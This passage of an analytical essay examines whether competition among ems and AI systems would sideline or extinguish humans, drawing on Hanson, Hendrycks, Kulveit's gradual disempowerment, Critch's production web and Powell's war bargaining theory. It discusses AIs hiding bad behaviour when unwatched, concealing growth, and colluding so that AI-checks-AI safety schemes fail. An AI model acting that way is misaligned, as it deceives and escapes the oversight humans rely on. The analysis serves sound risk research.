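Humans need food, clean air and a tolerable temperature throughout the competition. If the fastest way to grow would heat the planet until people couldn't live on it, a patient supporter of humans couldn't copy that strategy, because nobody would be left to help later. It would have to grow more slowly, so c would be above zero again. It could try to save frozen embryos or scans and restore humans afterwards, but by then every biological human would be dead.

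Patience also makes supporters hard to recognise. A mind that plans to help humans in a thousand subjective years behaves today just like one that never will, so humans couldn't tell which one to entrust with their savings. Even the patient mind might not know whether it will help, if its motives could drift during the wait. Still, the reply weakens the simple version of the selection argument, because spending on humans can be postponed almost entirely as long as someone keeps enough of them alive, and that might be cheap.

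### Taxing the selfish strategy

If every mind had to give up the same share of its growth to support humans, those that cared about humans would not fall behind those that didn't. Minds that evaded the levy would outgrow the rest, however, so the law would have to make evasion unprofitable. With a 5 percent levy, a 3.4 percent chance per doubling of having everything confiscated would cancel an evader's advantage. That seems manageable for police who can inspect computers, at least if the police aren't evading the levy themselves.

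Space is much harder to police. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested that nearby colonists would have to do the enforcing. In a March 1998 message to the same mailing list, Hanson explained that because colonists at the frontier already travel as fast as they can sustain, the resources needed to catch someone who slips ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. This problem barely arises on Earth, where a signal can reach any point on the surface in under a tenth of a second. Hanson's model is therefore a good reason to expect wild competition between the stars, but not in a city of ems.

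The main obstacle on Earth is applying the same rule to everyone. Hanson writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Biologists can predict behaviour from selection because coordination in nature is only local. A single country that refused to collect the levy could attract the selfish minds and outgrow its neighbours. Bostrom concluded in 2004 that only a singleton could reliably control evolution, by taxing some ways of life and subsidising others so that the kinds of beings we value could compete.

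Hendrycks proposes something looser, an "AI Leviathan" in which AIs cooperate against any that try to dominate the rest. He admits it would be useless if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and disastrous if the members colluded against humans. To prevent collusion, he wants the group to depend on humans in some way. But he also expects evolution to favor AIs that don't need humans, because they would be more efficient.

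He also recommends that governments give AIs no rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit our power to decide which AIs spread. That conflicts with proposals to let AIs own property so that they have something to lose by rebelling. Property makes an AI safer in the short term, but it also lets the fastest-growing AIs keep their gains and become a larger share of the population over time. A tax on growth might reconcile the two approaches, since it would leave AIs with savings to protect while removing the advantage of spending nothing on humans.

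Any such rule would have to be passed early. If its supporters began as 90 percent of minds and laws were decided by majority vote, supporters with a 5 percent handicap would lose their majority after 63 rounds of copying. Before then, they could pass a levy that ended the decline. Afterwards, they would have to persuade minds that had nothing to gain from the levy.

### Does competition favour kindness?

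Competition can also produce good values, as it did with human kindness. A group whose members help each other and punish cheats can usually beat a collection of loners, and affection, anger at cheats and a sense of fairness all help hold such groups together. Artificial minds might have even better reasons to cooperate. They could live a very long time, remember every betrayal and perhaps read each other's code, which would make cheating less attractive.

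Intense competition need not make everyone alike either. Plankton compete fiercely for the same light and nutrients, yet the sea contains many species of them. When one strategy becomes common, rarer ones can do better by exploiting its weaknesses. If something similar happened with minds, the handicap c would shrink as supporters of humans became scarce, and their share would level off above zero.

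Competition could plausibly favor minds that care about humans, because humans would own a large part of the early economy and would prefer to have their money managed by minds that cared about them. While that lasted, c could even be negative, with kind minds growing faster because they had more capital. But humans can only reward the appearance of kindness. Hendrycks observes that societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without getting rid of either, because clever individuals behave well when others are watching and badly when they aren't. If human owners were too trusting, their choice of managers would reward minds that were good at hiding bad behavior.

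A more basic difficulty is that AIs might cooperate with one another but not with humans. Hendrycks agrees that AIs could come to help one another, but they would have a reason to include humans only while humans had something to offer in return. He compares our position to that of ravens, with whom people rarely cooperate. Kinship wouldn't help, since we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Groups that are kind to their own members can also be vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are.

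The point about kinship is less clear for ems, which share human memories and feelings and so might see us as family in a way that designed AIs would not. But selection would favor whatever led to more copies of an em, and keeping humans alive would not. An em's fondness for humans, left over from its past, would last only if it barely reduced copying or if it came with the feelings that make ems good colleagues. I find the second possibility fairly plausible for the first generations, since a mind that felt nothing for old friends who could no longer repay it might also make a worrying business partner. But employers with many tweaks to choose from would eventually look for one that removed the fondness without making ems worse colleagues.

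Sincerely moral minds might not protect us either. Hendrycks gives the example of a powerful utilitarian AI that wants to maximise pleasure in the world. It might conclude that humans use too much space and energy for the pleasure they produce, and replace them with happier machines. So humans could die out even if competition favoured generous, honest and peaceful minds.

### From indifference to extinction

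The selection argument leads to a world indifferent to humans only if caring about them is a lasting disadvantage, minds vary, copying continues for many rounds, and no rule makes everyone share the disadvantage. Even then, humans would not necessarily go extinct. In his conclusion, Hendrycks warns that AIs could outcompete humans "and be what survives", but he also describes humans ending up as a "displaced, second-class species", which would still be alive. Ravens, for example, are numerous even though humans give them almost no help.

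Indifferent minds would kill everyone only if they wanted something humans couldn't live without, such as farmland or air at its present temperature. Tigers are more endangered than ravens because people want the places where tigers live, though hardly anyone involved wants tigers dead. How much of the Earth artificial minds would want is uncertain. Ems crowded into a few cities might want very little at first, but if their economy kept doubling, they would eventually find a use for the rest.

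Minds that don't care about humans would also have to be able to take human property. Hanson's hope for humans rests on ems needing secure property among themselves, and a mind that cares nothing for humans can need that as much as a kind one. Selection against caring therefore weakens his argument less than it weakens any plan that relies on minds being fond of us. It could still weaken property law indirectly if the minds that spread fastest were the best at finding exceptions to it, since biological humans would be an obvious exception.

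Finally, the remaining supporters would have to fail to keep humans alive. In the example with c = 5 percent, they are about one mind in 4,000 after 240 rounds. In a population of a trillion, that is about 240 million minds willing to look after eight billion humans, and in a rich economy they could easily pay for it. They could not win a war against the other 99.98 percent, but humans could survive under their care as long as the majority respected the supporters' property or could be paid to leave some habitable place alone.

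## Could humans die out without any war?

Minds indifferent to humans could drive them extinct in three steps without attacking anyone. First, institutions would stop needing humans as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. Then institutions would stop serving humans. Finally, production would change the planet until humans could no longer live on it. Most accounts describe humans' loss of power in detail but the deaths only briefly.

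### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how humans could lose their influence without a coup or an AI rebellion in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also published as a conference paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that markets and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because nothing would get done without human work. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

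In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Most money therefore reaches people through their work and returns to companies when they shop. If AI did the work, the money would go to whoever owned or controlled the AI, and companies would produce what those buyers wanted. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't. People would also stop learning skills they expected machines to take over, which would make them more dependent on the machines.

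Governments also depend on people, both as taxpayers and as police and soldiers, who come from the population and can refuse to fire on it. A state that taxed AI companies and automated its police would have much less reason to keep its citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their people.

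Their point about culture is the most relevant to extinction. Harmful ideologies have always needed living believers, so a movement that killed all its followers would end. If AI systems could spread and act on an ideology by themselves, it could outlast every human who held it.

Even if a healthy government tried to repair a failing economy by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would come to depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence and building better democratic institutions, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

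The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans may be richer than ever while their share of the economy shrinks to almost nothing. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until humans can't afford necessities. Only the second threatens lives directly. The paper covers the further step to extinction in little more than a sentence, arguing that extinction could plausibly follow because the loss of power would be global and permanent and human flourishing takes substantial resources. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, welcomed the paper and went further, writing that humans would be unlikely to survive such a world for long.

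*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) questions the argument's assumption that present institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the conclusions that depend on it need rethinking. Kulveit and colleagues admit that today's institutions are far from perfect. But the standard that matters for extinction is very low. Today's institutions keep most of eight billion people fed, and huge numbers could die if that stopped, however badly they do everything else.

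### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch had already told stories in which this process ends in extinction. In the first, companies buy software that helps managers and then replaces them. Highly automated companies make deals faster, so the others have to automate too. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with each other, until together they can build and power everything they need. Critch calls this network a "production web".

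At first, workers leave with generous retirement packages and goods become very cheap, so lawyers struggle to show that the companies have harmed anyone. By the time everybody agrees that the companies are on course to kill people, their factories are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have any reason to please humans. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and the last people die.

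Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to avoid being left behind, and the ending is the same each time. Countries with strict rules either loosen them or lose importance. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing or closing one company would therefore achieve little while the pressure to produce remained.

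In a review posted below the stories, a reader objects that they assume much of the economy always makes the most efficient change, when large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers can push back. This is a good reason to expect the process to take longer than in the stories. A more basic problem is that shareholders need air and food, so an AI manager that really served them would warn them that its factories were ruining the air, and would work as hard to secure food as to secure steel. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque patterns left over from training, so his stories depend on both competition and AI that doesn't quite do what its owners want.

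Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, describes how humans could die out even if AI obeys them. He expects 1 to 10 percent of humans to accept machines as our successors and to gain power by helping to automate everything, until they die too. He calls their attitude "successionism" and the process "industrial dehumanization". He estimates a 50 percent chance that this process kills everyone, in addition to the risk of losing control of early AI. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimates that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps 10 percent, would be fine with human extinction.

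These conversations are some evidence that such people exist, but much weaker evidence about what they would do once their own families were going hungry. One commenter on the essay at LessWrong pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. The commenter expected that the harder task would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on which policies would stop it, and thought AI could help with both.

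Critch wants to protect industries that serve humans and not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that some businesses always profit from keeping people alive. He works on a healthcare company partly for this reason. When another LessWrong commenter asked how humans could keep such protection without economic, political or military power, Critch replied that, almost by definition, humans must keep some power to avoid extinction. That is true, but it makes the industries seem more a result of human power than a source of it, because hospitals have customers only while patients, or someone on their behalf, can pay.

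### How much of the planet do people need?

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (TW) of power, and roughly 120,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. A person needs about 120 watts of food, so eight billion people need about 1 TW, less than 0.001% of that sunlight. Crops turn very little sunlight into food, which is why they take up about a tenth of the land. People could also grow food under lamps. If each watt of food took 100 watts of electricity, feeding everyone would take about 100 TW, which is five times what humanity now uses for all purposes but less than 0.1% of the sunlight. Desalinating enough seawater to give each person 50 litres of fresh water a day would add less than 0.1 TW.

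So although Kulveit and colleagues are right that human flourishing takes substantial resources today, a much larger economy could keep everyone alive very cheaply.

The danger comes from the growth itself. Energy use would equal all the sunlight at the surface after

log₂(120,000 / 20) ≈ 12.6 doublings,

and people would be in trouble well before that. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight yield about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so 20 TW would take 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. Fusion or other nuclear power would need little land but would add heat, because nearly all the energy we use ends up as heat. For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 2,000 TW and eventually warms the planet by around 3°C.

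| Doublings of energy use | Total | If all from solar panels | If all from fusion | At one doubling a month | At one doubling every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,600 TW | Half of all ice-free land | About 4°C warmer | 7 months | 105 years |
| 8 | 5,100 TW | All ice-free land | About 8°C warmer | 8 months | 120 years |
| 10 | 20,000 TW | The whole Earth, oceans included | About 30°C warmer | 10 months | 150 years |
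| 13 | 160,000 TW | More than all the sunlight | Far too hot for people | 13 months | 195 years |

The larger temperature figures are crude because they extend a rule for small changes far beyond its usual range. The oceans would also delay much of the warming by years, and the economy could grow faster than its energy use if machines became more efficient. Still, a growing economy would start to compete with people for the Earth after seven or eight doublings of energy use, well before the thirteenth. If an em economy grew as fast as Hanson expects, governments would have less than a year to respond.

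Machines would share some of our interest in a cool planet, because computers are easier to run when they are easy to cool, but they have no such interest in farmland. Oxygen is the least convincing item on Critch's list, because burning all known coal, oil and gas would use up only a few percent of the oxygen in the air.

Farmland would become expensive long before solar panels covered it all. An average person's food takes about 2,000 square metres of cropland. Panels on that land would yield about 80 kilowatts, more than 600 times the energy in the food. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would sell for about $35,000 a year, before subtracting the cost of the panels. Most people alive today couldn't outbid a buyer who wanted the land for solar power. Growing food under lamps would take only about 12 kilowatts per person, or $5,000 a year, which is still more than many people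 earn.

So whether people ate would depend on what they owned and whether anyone enforced their claim to it. If humans had a secure right to one thousandth of the 120,000 TW, each person would have 15 kilowatts, enough to grow food under lamps. Without that right, they could starve even though feeding them would take only a tiny share of the economy's resources.

### From disempowerment to extinction

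Even mass starvation would not necessarily cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that civilisation could collapse and still leave many people alive, because humans live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. Anyone who predicts extinction must therefore explain why intervention, biological survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail. The paper gives no probabilities. Its detailed list of failures covers sudden catastrophes, but the same questions apply to a slow decline.

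Sienicki and Sienicki write Q for the chance that humans avoid extinction once a hazardous process has begun. The chance of extinction can then be split into four parts:

1 − Q = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄,

where each f is the chance that one of the four protections fails, given that those before it have failed. If each f were 50 percent, extinction would follow disempowerment about 6 percent of the time. If each were 90 percent, it would follow about 66 percent of the time. These inputs are only illustrations, but they show why two people who agree that humans will lose power can disagree tenfold about whether they will die out.

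Intervention might fail because people noticed too late or because stopping would hurt too much. In one of Critch's stories, governments find that they could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. This is plausible while the web still feeds people and less so once it has begun to starve them, though by then they might have lost the means to fight. The speed of growth matters a great deal, because people could attempt reform many times over a century but might not have time for even one attempt in eight months.

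Neglect alone probably wouldn't kill everyone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need, and this could kill billions in cities. But hundreds of millions of people grow much of their own food, and many of them would still have enough to eat if the rest of the economy stopped supplying them. For all of them to die, something would have to take or poison their land, or make the climate unlivable.

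Humans might also dwindle by having too few children. AI partners, which Kulveit and colleagues mention as an early sign of cultural change, could speed this up. But if each generation were half the size of the one before, a population of eight billion would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to disappear. Any community that kept having larger families would grow in the meantime.

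If the open air became deadly, people could live in sealed, cooled buildings. Ten thousand people using 100 kilowatts each would need one gigawatt, the output of a large power station. They would also need spare parts and suppliers willing to trade with them, so people who had already lost everything couldn't build such a refuge by themselves.

For humans to survive, only one powerful group would need to look after some of them. If each of 100 groups had an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance of all 100 failing to do so would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. But the groups wouldn't be independent, because they would all face the same competition, so a world with many powers may be less safe than this figure suggests. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that shared weaknesses can make several safeguards fail together.

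Peaceful extinction is most plausible if many producers together ruin the climate or the air and nobody pays for sealed shelters, because no single group could keep the planet cool while the others kept heating it. It is much less plausible if land only becomes expensive, since one stubborn owner could fence off a valley and keep some people alive there.

### Who could keep a claim on the Earth?

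*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing, because people who lost their wages could still own capital, like the human pensioners in Hanson's em world. By default only a small fraction of humans would own much capital, but they would be enough to continue the species.

Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital doesn't preserve power during rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost its position to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution despite a strong start. This is good evidence that old owners can lose their influence but poor evidence that they die as a result, since the aristocrats didn't starve.

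Owners could still lose their land legally. Someone who owned the field that fed them wouldn't have to pay its rising rent, but might have to pay tax on its rising value. If a field could earn $35,000 a year, a buyer who wanted a 5 percent return would pay $700,000 for it, and a 1 percent property tax would be $7,000 a year. A subsistence farmer couldn't pay that and could be evicted.

A state that followed its constitution could exempt such land or guarantee everyone food. Automated police might refuse unlawful orders more reliably than human police do. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government doesn't have to abandon its people once it has another source of income. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, and a fully automated state would not. A constitution would also have little force abroad, and a neighbour that allowed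 unlimited growth could overheat both countries.

AI systems loyal to individual people would help most with noticing the danger and agreeing on a response. Almost every owner would want to know if their investments were going to kill them, and their AIs could quickly negotiate limits with each other. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that one version of the threat requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power, and calls that version interesting and perhaps plausible. AIs that truly served their owners would rule out that version, but not the threat from Critch's successionists, whose AIs would serve them just as faithfully. Loyal AIs would also do little for people too poor to have their own.

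Another reply is that humans would need so little land that others might leave them some. One percent of the ice-free land is 1.3 million square kilometres, about the size of Peru. If it were all good farmland, it could feed 650 million people. Giving up 1 percent of its room would set a growing economy back by log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 of a doubling. This is less than half a day if the economy doubles monthly, and under three months if it doubles every 15 years. People already protect about a sixth of the world's land for nature, even though animals can't pay for it, because some people care about wildlife and can get laws passed. A human reserve would likewise need supporters who care about humans and can get laws passed.

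Keeping the reserve cool would cost far more than the land. To limit the extra warming to about 3°C, everyone outside would have to cap their total heat output at around 2,000 TW, which they would reach after fewer than seven doublings. If the machine economy were to keep growing on Earth, it might be cheaper to house the humans under a cooled roof.

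## Would many powerful minds keep the peace, and would humans survive if they did not?

Powers sharing the Earth's land and its limited capacity for waste heat would have many disputes, but they need not fight over them. War destroys part of what both sides want, so some peaceful division would usually leave both better off than war would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on such a division. His answers don't depend on the leaders being human, so they also apply to ems and designed AI.

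### Why rational rivals fight

Fearon gave most weight to two causes of war. The first is private information. Each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than its rival does, and has a reason to bluff, so a side that underestimates its rival may offer too little and end up at war. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one can't trust the other to keep it later. Fearon also considered indivisible prizes, such as a holy site, but believed that leaders could usually offer other concessions to compensate.

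Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that an indivisible prize isn't a separate cause of war. Two equally strong sides could toss a coin for a holy site, which would give each the same chance of getting it as a war would, without the destruction. They fight only if the loser of the toss might attack anyway, which is a commitment problem.

Powell also worked out when a change in strength leads to war between sides that know everything about each other. Suppose two equal powers each receive half of the world's income, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that income and give the winner the rest. Each power could expect 40 percent of today's income from a war (half of the remaining 80), so neither attacks. Now suppose one of them will soon be strong enough to win 80 percent of the time. It could then expect 64 percent from a war and would refuse any deal that gave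 it less. The other power would get at most 36 percent, so it does better by attacking now, while it can still expect 40. Both would prefer a permanent even split to this war, but the rising power can't guarantee that it will keep to the split once it is stronger.

The rising power could try to prevent an attack by handing over its whole income until the shift. The declining power would then get 60 points more than from a war in that first period, but 4 points less in every later one. If it gave sixteen or more later periods the same weight as the first, it would still attack.

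For sides that care enough about the future, Powell's condition for war is

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning from one round of bargaining to the next, and d is the fraction of income that war destroys. In the example, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2. Solving for Δ gives the smallest shift that makes war worthwhile:

| Share of income that war destroys | Shift in the chance of winning that leads to war |
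|---|---|
| 2 percent | More than 2 percentage points |
| 10 percent | More than 11 points |
| 20 percent | More than 25 points |
| 33 percent | More than 50 points |
| 50 percent or more | No shift is large enough |

The same thresholds apply to surprise attacks. If a power wins 65 percent of the time when it strikes first and 35 percent when its rival does, the gap is 30 percentage points. A power that holds back today risks losing those 30 points if its rival strikes first tomorrow.

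Peace can also fail because deterrence costs too much. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote in a letter that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. Powell uses the letter to illustrate how a power that can deter its rival might still prefer to pay for one war than to pay for arms forever. In the simplest case, two equal powers each spend a fraction m of their income on arms, war destroys a fraction d of all income, and the winner can disarm. As a share of their combined income, each power then expects 0.5(1 − m) from peace and 0.5(1 − d) from war, so war is more attractive whenever m is greater than d.

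### Minds that copy, inspect and grow

Ems or AIs that could read each other's code might find it hard to bluff. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, suggest that AI systems could use this transparency to build trust and make credible commitments, although they note that many of the results so far are theoretical. But reading a mind's code wouldn't reveal how many copies of it were running on hidden computers. A power that opened its code to a rival might also expose weaknesses that the rival could attack.

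Better information doesn't guarantee peace either. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned that nothing it was prepared to give would satisfy Hitler. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, even though fighters usually have an accurate picture of each other's strength by then. Two AIs that read each other's goals perfectly might also discover that they had good reason to fight.

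Fast growth could let one power overtake its rival within months, but fast minds would also bargain faster, which would reduce Powell's Δ, the shift in power per round of bargaining. An economy that doubles every month grows 180 times as fast as today's, but Hanson's typical em thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human. Growth would therefore seem more than five times slower to these ems than it does to us, and they would have more subjective time to adjust their deals to each doubling. A sudden shift would be more dangerous to them than steady growth. One side could discover a better design for minds, or a flaw in its rival's security, and the balance of power could change before the other side knew there was anything to discuss.

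Humans wouldn't have this extra time. If human governments expected their chance of winning a war against ems to fall from 90 percent to 10 percent before they could agree on a treaty, Δ would be 0.8. Attacking at once would then make sense unless the war destroyed at least 44 percent of everything. Ems could promise to respect human property forever, but humans could rely on that promise only as far as they could rely on the courts to enforce it after the shift. So humans might well start the first war of the em era. Ems that foresaw this would have a reason to hide their growth until it was too late to stop, which would bring back the problem of private information. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes a related argument and concludes that both of Fearon's main causes, especially commitment problems, contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

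Copying would reduce the losses from war. A soldier with a recent backup would lose only a few days of memories by dying, and the winner could fill captured computers with copies of its own minds within hours. Most of the damage would be to hardware, and an economy that doubled every month could replace half its machines in a month. Minds that planned for the distant future might consider that a small loss. In Powell's terms, d would be low, so even a slight shift in power could lead to war.

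On the other hand, copies of one mind might be harder to lead into a war that benefited only their rulers. Powell considers a country whose ruling faction must give its domestic opponents some minimum share of income to keep them from revolting. Suppose that share is 10 percent, each country has an even chance of winning, and war destroys a fifth of the income. The faction has a 50 percent chance of staying in power in peacetime and a 90 percent chance after a victory. It then prefers war to any deal that gives its country less than about 66 percent of the total income, but the other country would concede at most 60 percent, so they fight. If the factions had to share equally, the ruling faction would lose no income by losing power, so it would not have this reason to fight. The same would be true of a clan of copies that pooled everything, at least until different jobs and memories split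 it into ordinary factions.

Copies might also be able to trust one another in situations where people can't. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Hammond and colleagues describe how an AI facing a near-copy might expect its opponent to make the same choice it does, and so decide to cooperate. Rivals built by different companies would have less reason to expect this.

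A mind that could bind itself to a promise could make peace more easily, but it could also make more convincing threats. Hammond and colleagues list extortion and mistaken commitments among the dangers. If a power programmed itself to retaliate automatically, for example, a false alarm could start a war nobody wanted.

Experiments with language models give little reason to expect peace by default. Hammond and colleagues report one by Piatti and others, in which 15 models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time. In another, by Rivera and others, models ran eight simulated countries, and all five models tested escalated conflicts even when they had peaceful alternatives. Both experiments date from 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. The models also had nothing at stake, while a real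 power would have a great deal to lose.

### When computing power is easy to steal

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if attackers can easily steal it.

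Under Powell's thresholds, a surprise attack might be worthwhile even if it captured only a small share of the victim's computers. Suppose two powers each hold half of the world's computers, and each one's chance of winning a war equals its share. If a surprise attack lets one power take a fraction s of the other's machines, the attacker ends up with (1 + s)/2 of all computers and the victim with (1 − s)/2, so the advantage of striking first is s. If the war destroyed a fifth of everything, an attack would be worthwhile only if s were above 25 percent. But hackers might capture most machines intact and destroy only 2 percent, in which case any s above about 2 percent would be enough, so less destructive weapons might make war more likely.

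A war fought entirely by hacking might be fairly harmless to humans, even if someone else ended up running the power stations. The danger is that a side about to lose all its computers would have little reason to hold back its other weapons.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. Power would then shift less in each round of bargaining. Computers have become much faster since 2014, but the first ems might still arrive slowly and in small numbers if each one needs tens of thousands of top-end chips, as the 2026 memo on emulation estimates. Designed AI isn't limited in this way, since companies already run enormous numbers of copies.

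With less confidence, they suggest that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because there would be more ems at the start. They also tentatively favour open research, because they see some reason to think that computers can be made secure. Openness would make emulation safer if owners can keep their computers secure, but might make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

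### Humans as bystanders

Humans could die in a war between artificial minds even if neither side were hostile to them. The number of human deaths would depend mainly on the weapons used.

Explosives would probably harm ems more than humans. A one-megaton bomb flattens most ordinary buildings within about seven kilometres, so a single bomb could wreck most of an em city 15 kilometres across. Destroying every town where humans live would take many thousands of bombs. An em city that escaped the blast would still stop if it lost power or cooling. Humans in the countryside would survive the explosions, and those who grew their own food might also survive the collapse of trade, provided smoke and fallout didn't ruin their harvests.

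Because em cities are so fragile, a surprise attack could be decisive. An attacker who wanted the computers would look for weapons that left them intact. The worst of these for humans would be weapons that kill only living things, such as an engineered virus or nerve gas. A government that releases a plague today risks killing its own soldiers and families, but ems are software and couldn't catch it.

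A power at war might have several reasons to use such a weapon. Humans might own its rival's factories or repair its rival's machines. A power that didn't care about humans could also threaten to kill them all unless a rival that did care surrendered. Minds that cared about humans would then be at a disadvantage in war as well as in business. Or the attacker might want the farmland for solar panels and use the war as an opportunity to take it.

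The speed of the war would make it hard for humans to protect themselves. A typical em lives through almost three subjective years in a day. Missiles and factories would still operate at ordinary speed, but ems could plan, debate and launch an attack while most humans were asleep. Humans would have little time to surrender or evacuate, and perhaps none to choose a side.

Even so, a war that killed nearly everyone might not cause extinction. If it killed 99.9 percent of humans, eight million would be left, roughly as many as lived before farming began. A virus might miss people on remote islands or submarines, and some people would probably be immune. Survivors of past wars rebuilt their towns and had children, but after a war among artificial minds, the winners might take over the land before the survivors could recover, and they wouldn't need human workers to rebuild. Extinction would therefore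 most plausibly take two steps. The war would kill most humans and destroy the societies that could defend the rest, and then the winners would hunt down the survivors or make their land uninhabitable. Winners who were indifferent to humans might leave the survivors alone for a long time if they had no use for the survivors' land.

### Would rivals protect humans from one another?

Rivalry among AIs might also protect humans. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, compares a world under one AI with a world of several AIs that can't destroy or control each other. Wu concludes that humans would be safer with several, whether the AIs were friendly, hostile or something in between.

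If a single hostile AI ruled the world, human survival would depend entirely on what it wanted. If there were several, one AI might block another's attempt to exterminate humans because the extermination would strengthen its rival. The AIs might also be too busy with each other to attack humans, who could quietly recover some strength. Friendly AIs could agree on rules in advance and punish any member that did something extreme, such as drugging everybody because it had misunderstood a request to make people happy. If only some AIs were friendly, humans could side with them against the others.

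Wu cites a Chinese proverb in which a fisherman profits from a fight between a snipe and a clam. But he profits because he is stronger than either animal, whereas the humans in Wu's hostile world would be weaker than any of the AIs.

The claim that one AI would block another's extermination of humans also assumes that the AIs can't agree to share the gains. If ten equal AIs each took a tenth of the land where humans live, all of them would be richer and the balance of power between them would stay the same. They might still fail to agree because each bluffed about how much it deserved, feared that another would use its new land to attack, or worried about being robbed next, which is the fear that Hanson relies on. The first two obstacles also cause wars, so AIs that were better at making deals would fight each other less often, but could also more easily agree to divide up everything humans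 owned. Humans would be safest if the AIs were good at keeping deals and humans were a party to them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares humans among powerful AIs to chimpanzees among humans. Human groups have competed and fought throughout history without any group ruling the world, and chimpanzees have gained no power from it. Chimpanzees are endangered but not extinct, so the comparison is stronger evidence that humans would lose power than that they would die out. People who protect chimpanzees usually do so because they care about them, and hardly ever to weaken a rival country.

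Carl Shulman argues that AIs with different goals could act together against humans. An AI that wanted paperclips and one that wanted staples might each expect to get more from half the world than from working for people who wanted neither. Once a few AIs had joined, the rest might follow to avoid ending up with nothing. But if the AIs expected the plot to fail, the same incentive could lead them to warn humans, since informers might be the only ones who kept their property.

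Rivals could also stop some attacks more easily than others. They might defend a human city against an army, but a single power could release a virus before anyone else knew. Adding powers increases the number that might protect humans, but also the number that could kill everyone. If each of 100 powers had an independent 0.1 percent chance of releasing such a virus in a given period, the chance that at least one would do it would be about 9.5 percent.

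### When AIs cooperate too well

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AIs into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but get in each other's way. In one of their experiments, two AI models had to make way for emergency vehicles. When one had learned American driving rules and the other Indian ones, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Conflict is any failure of agents with different goals to cooperate, from overfishing to war. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually in secret and at someone else's expense.

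Wars could start through miscoordination as well as conflict, for example if two allies misread each other's signals. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AIs get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but they warn that conflict and collusion could worsen.

AIs may collude without being told to, because they can learn that it benefits them. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and investigators found that this raised profit margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. This is far from a conspiracy against humanity, but it shows that separate systems meant to compete can end up doing something closer to cooperating. Many plans for making AI safe rely on one system to check another, which fails if the two cooperate.

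## Would a world of many minds stay that way?

A multipolar world could end if its artificial minds cooperated so closely that they merged into one power, if one power conquered the rest, or if a new kind of mind displaced them all. Conquest would endanger humans during the fighting and leave them at the mercy of one ruler. A merger would be safer if humans were a party to it. Displacement would probably be the worst, because the new minds might not honour arrangements that humans had made with the old ones.

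### Copies that act as one

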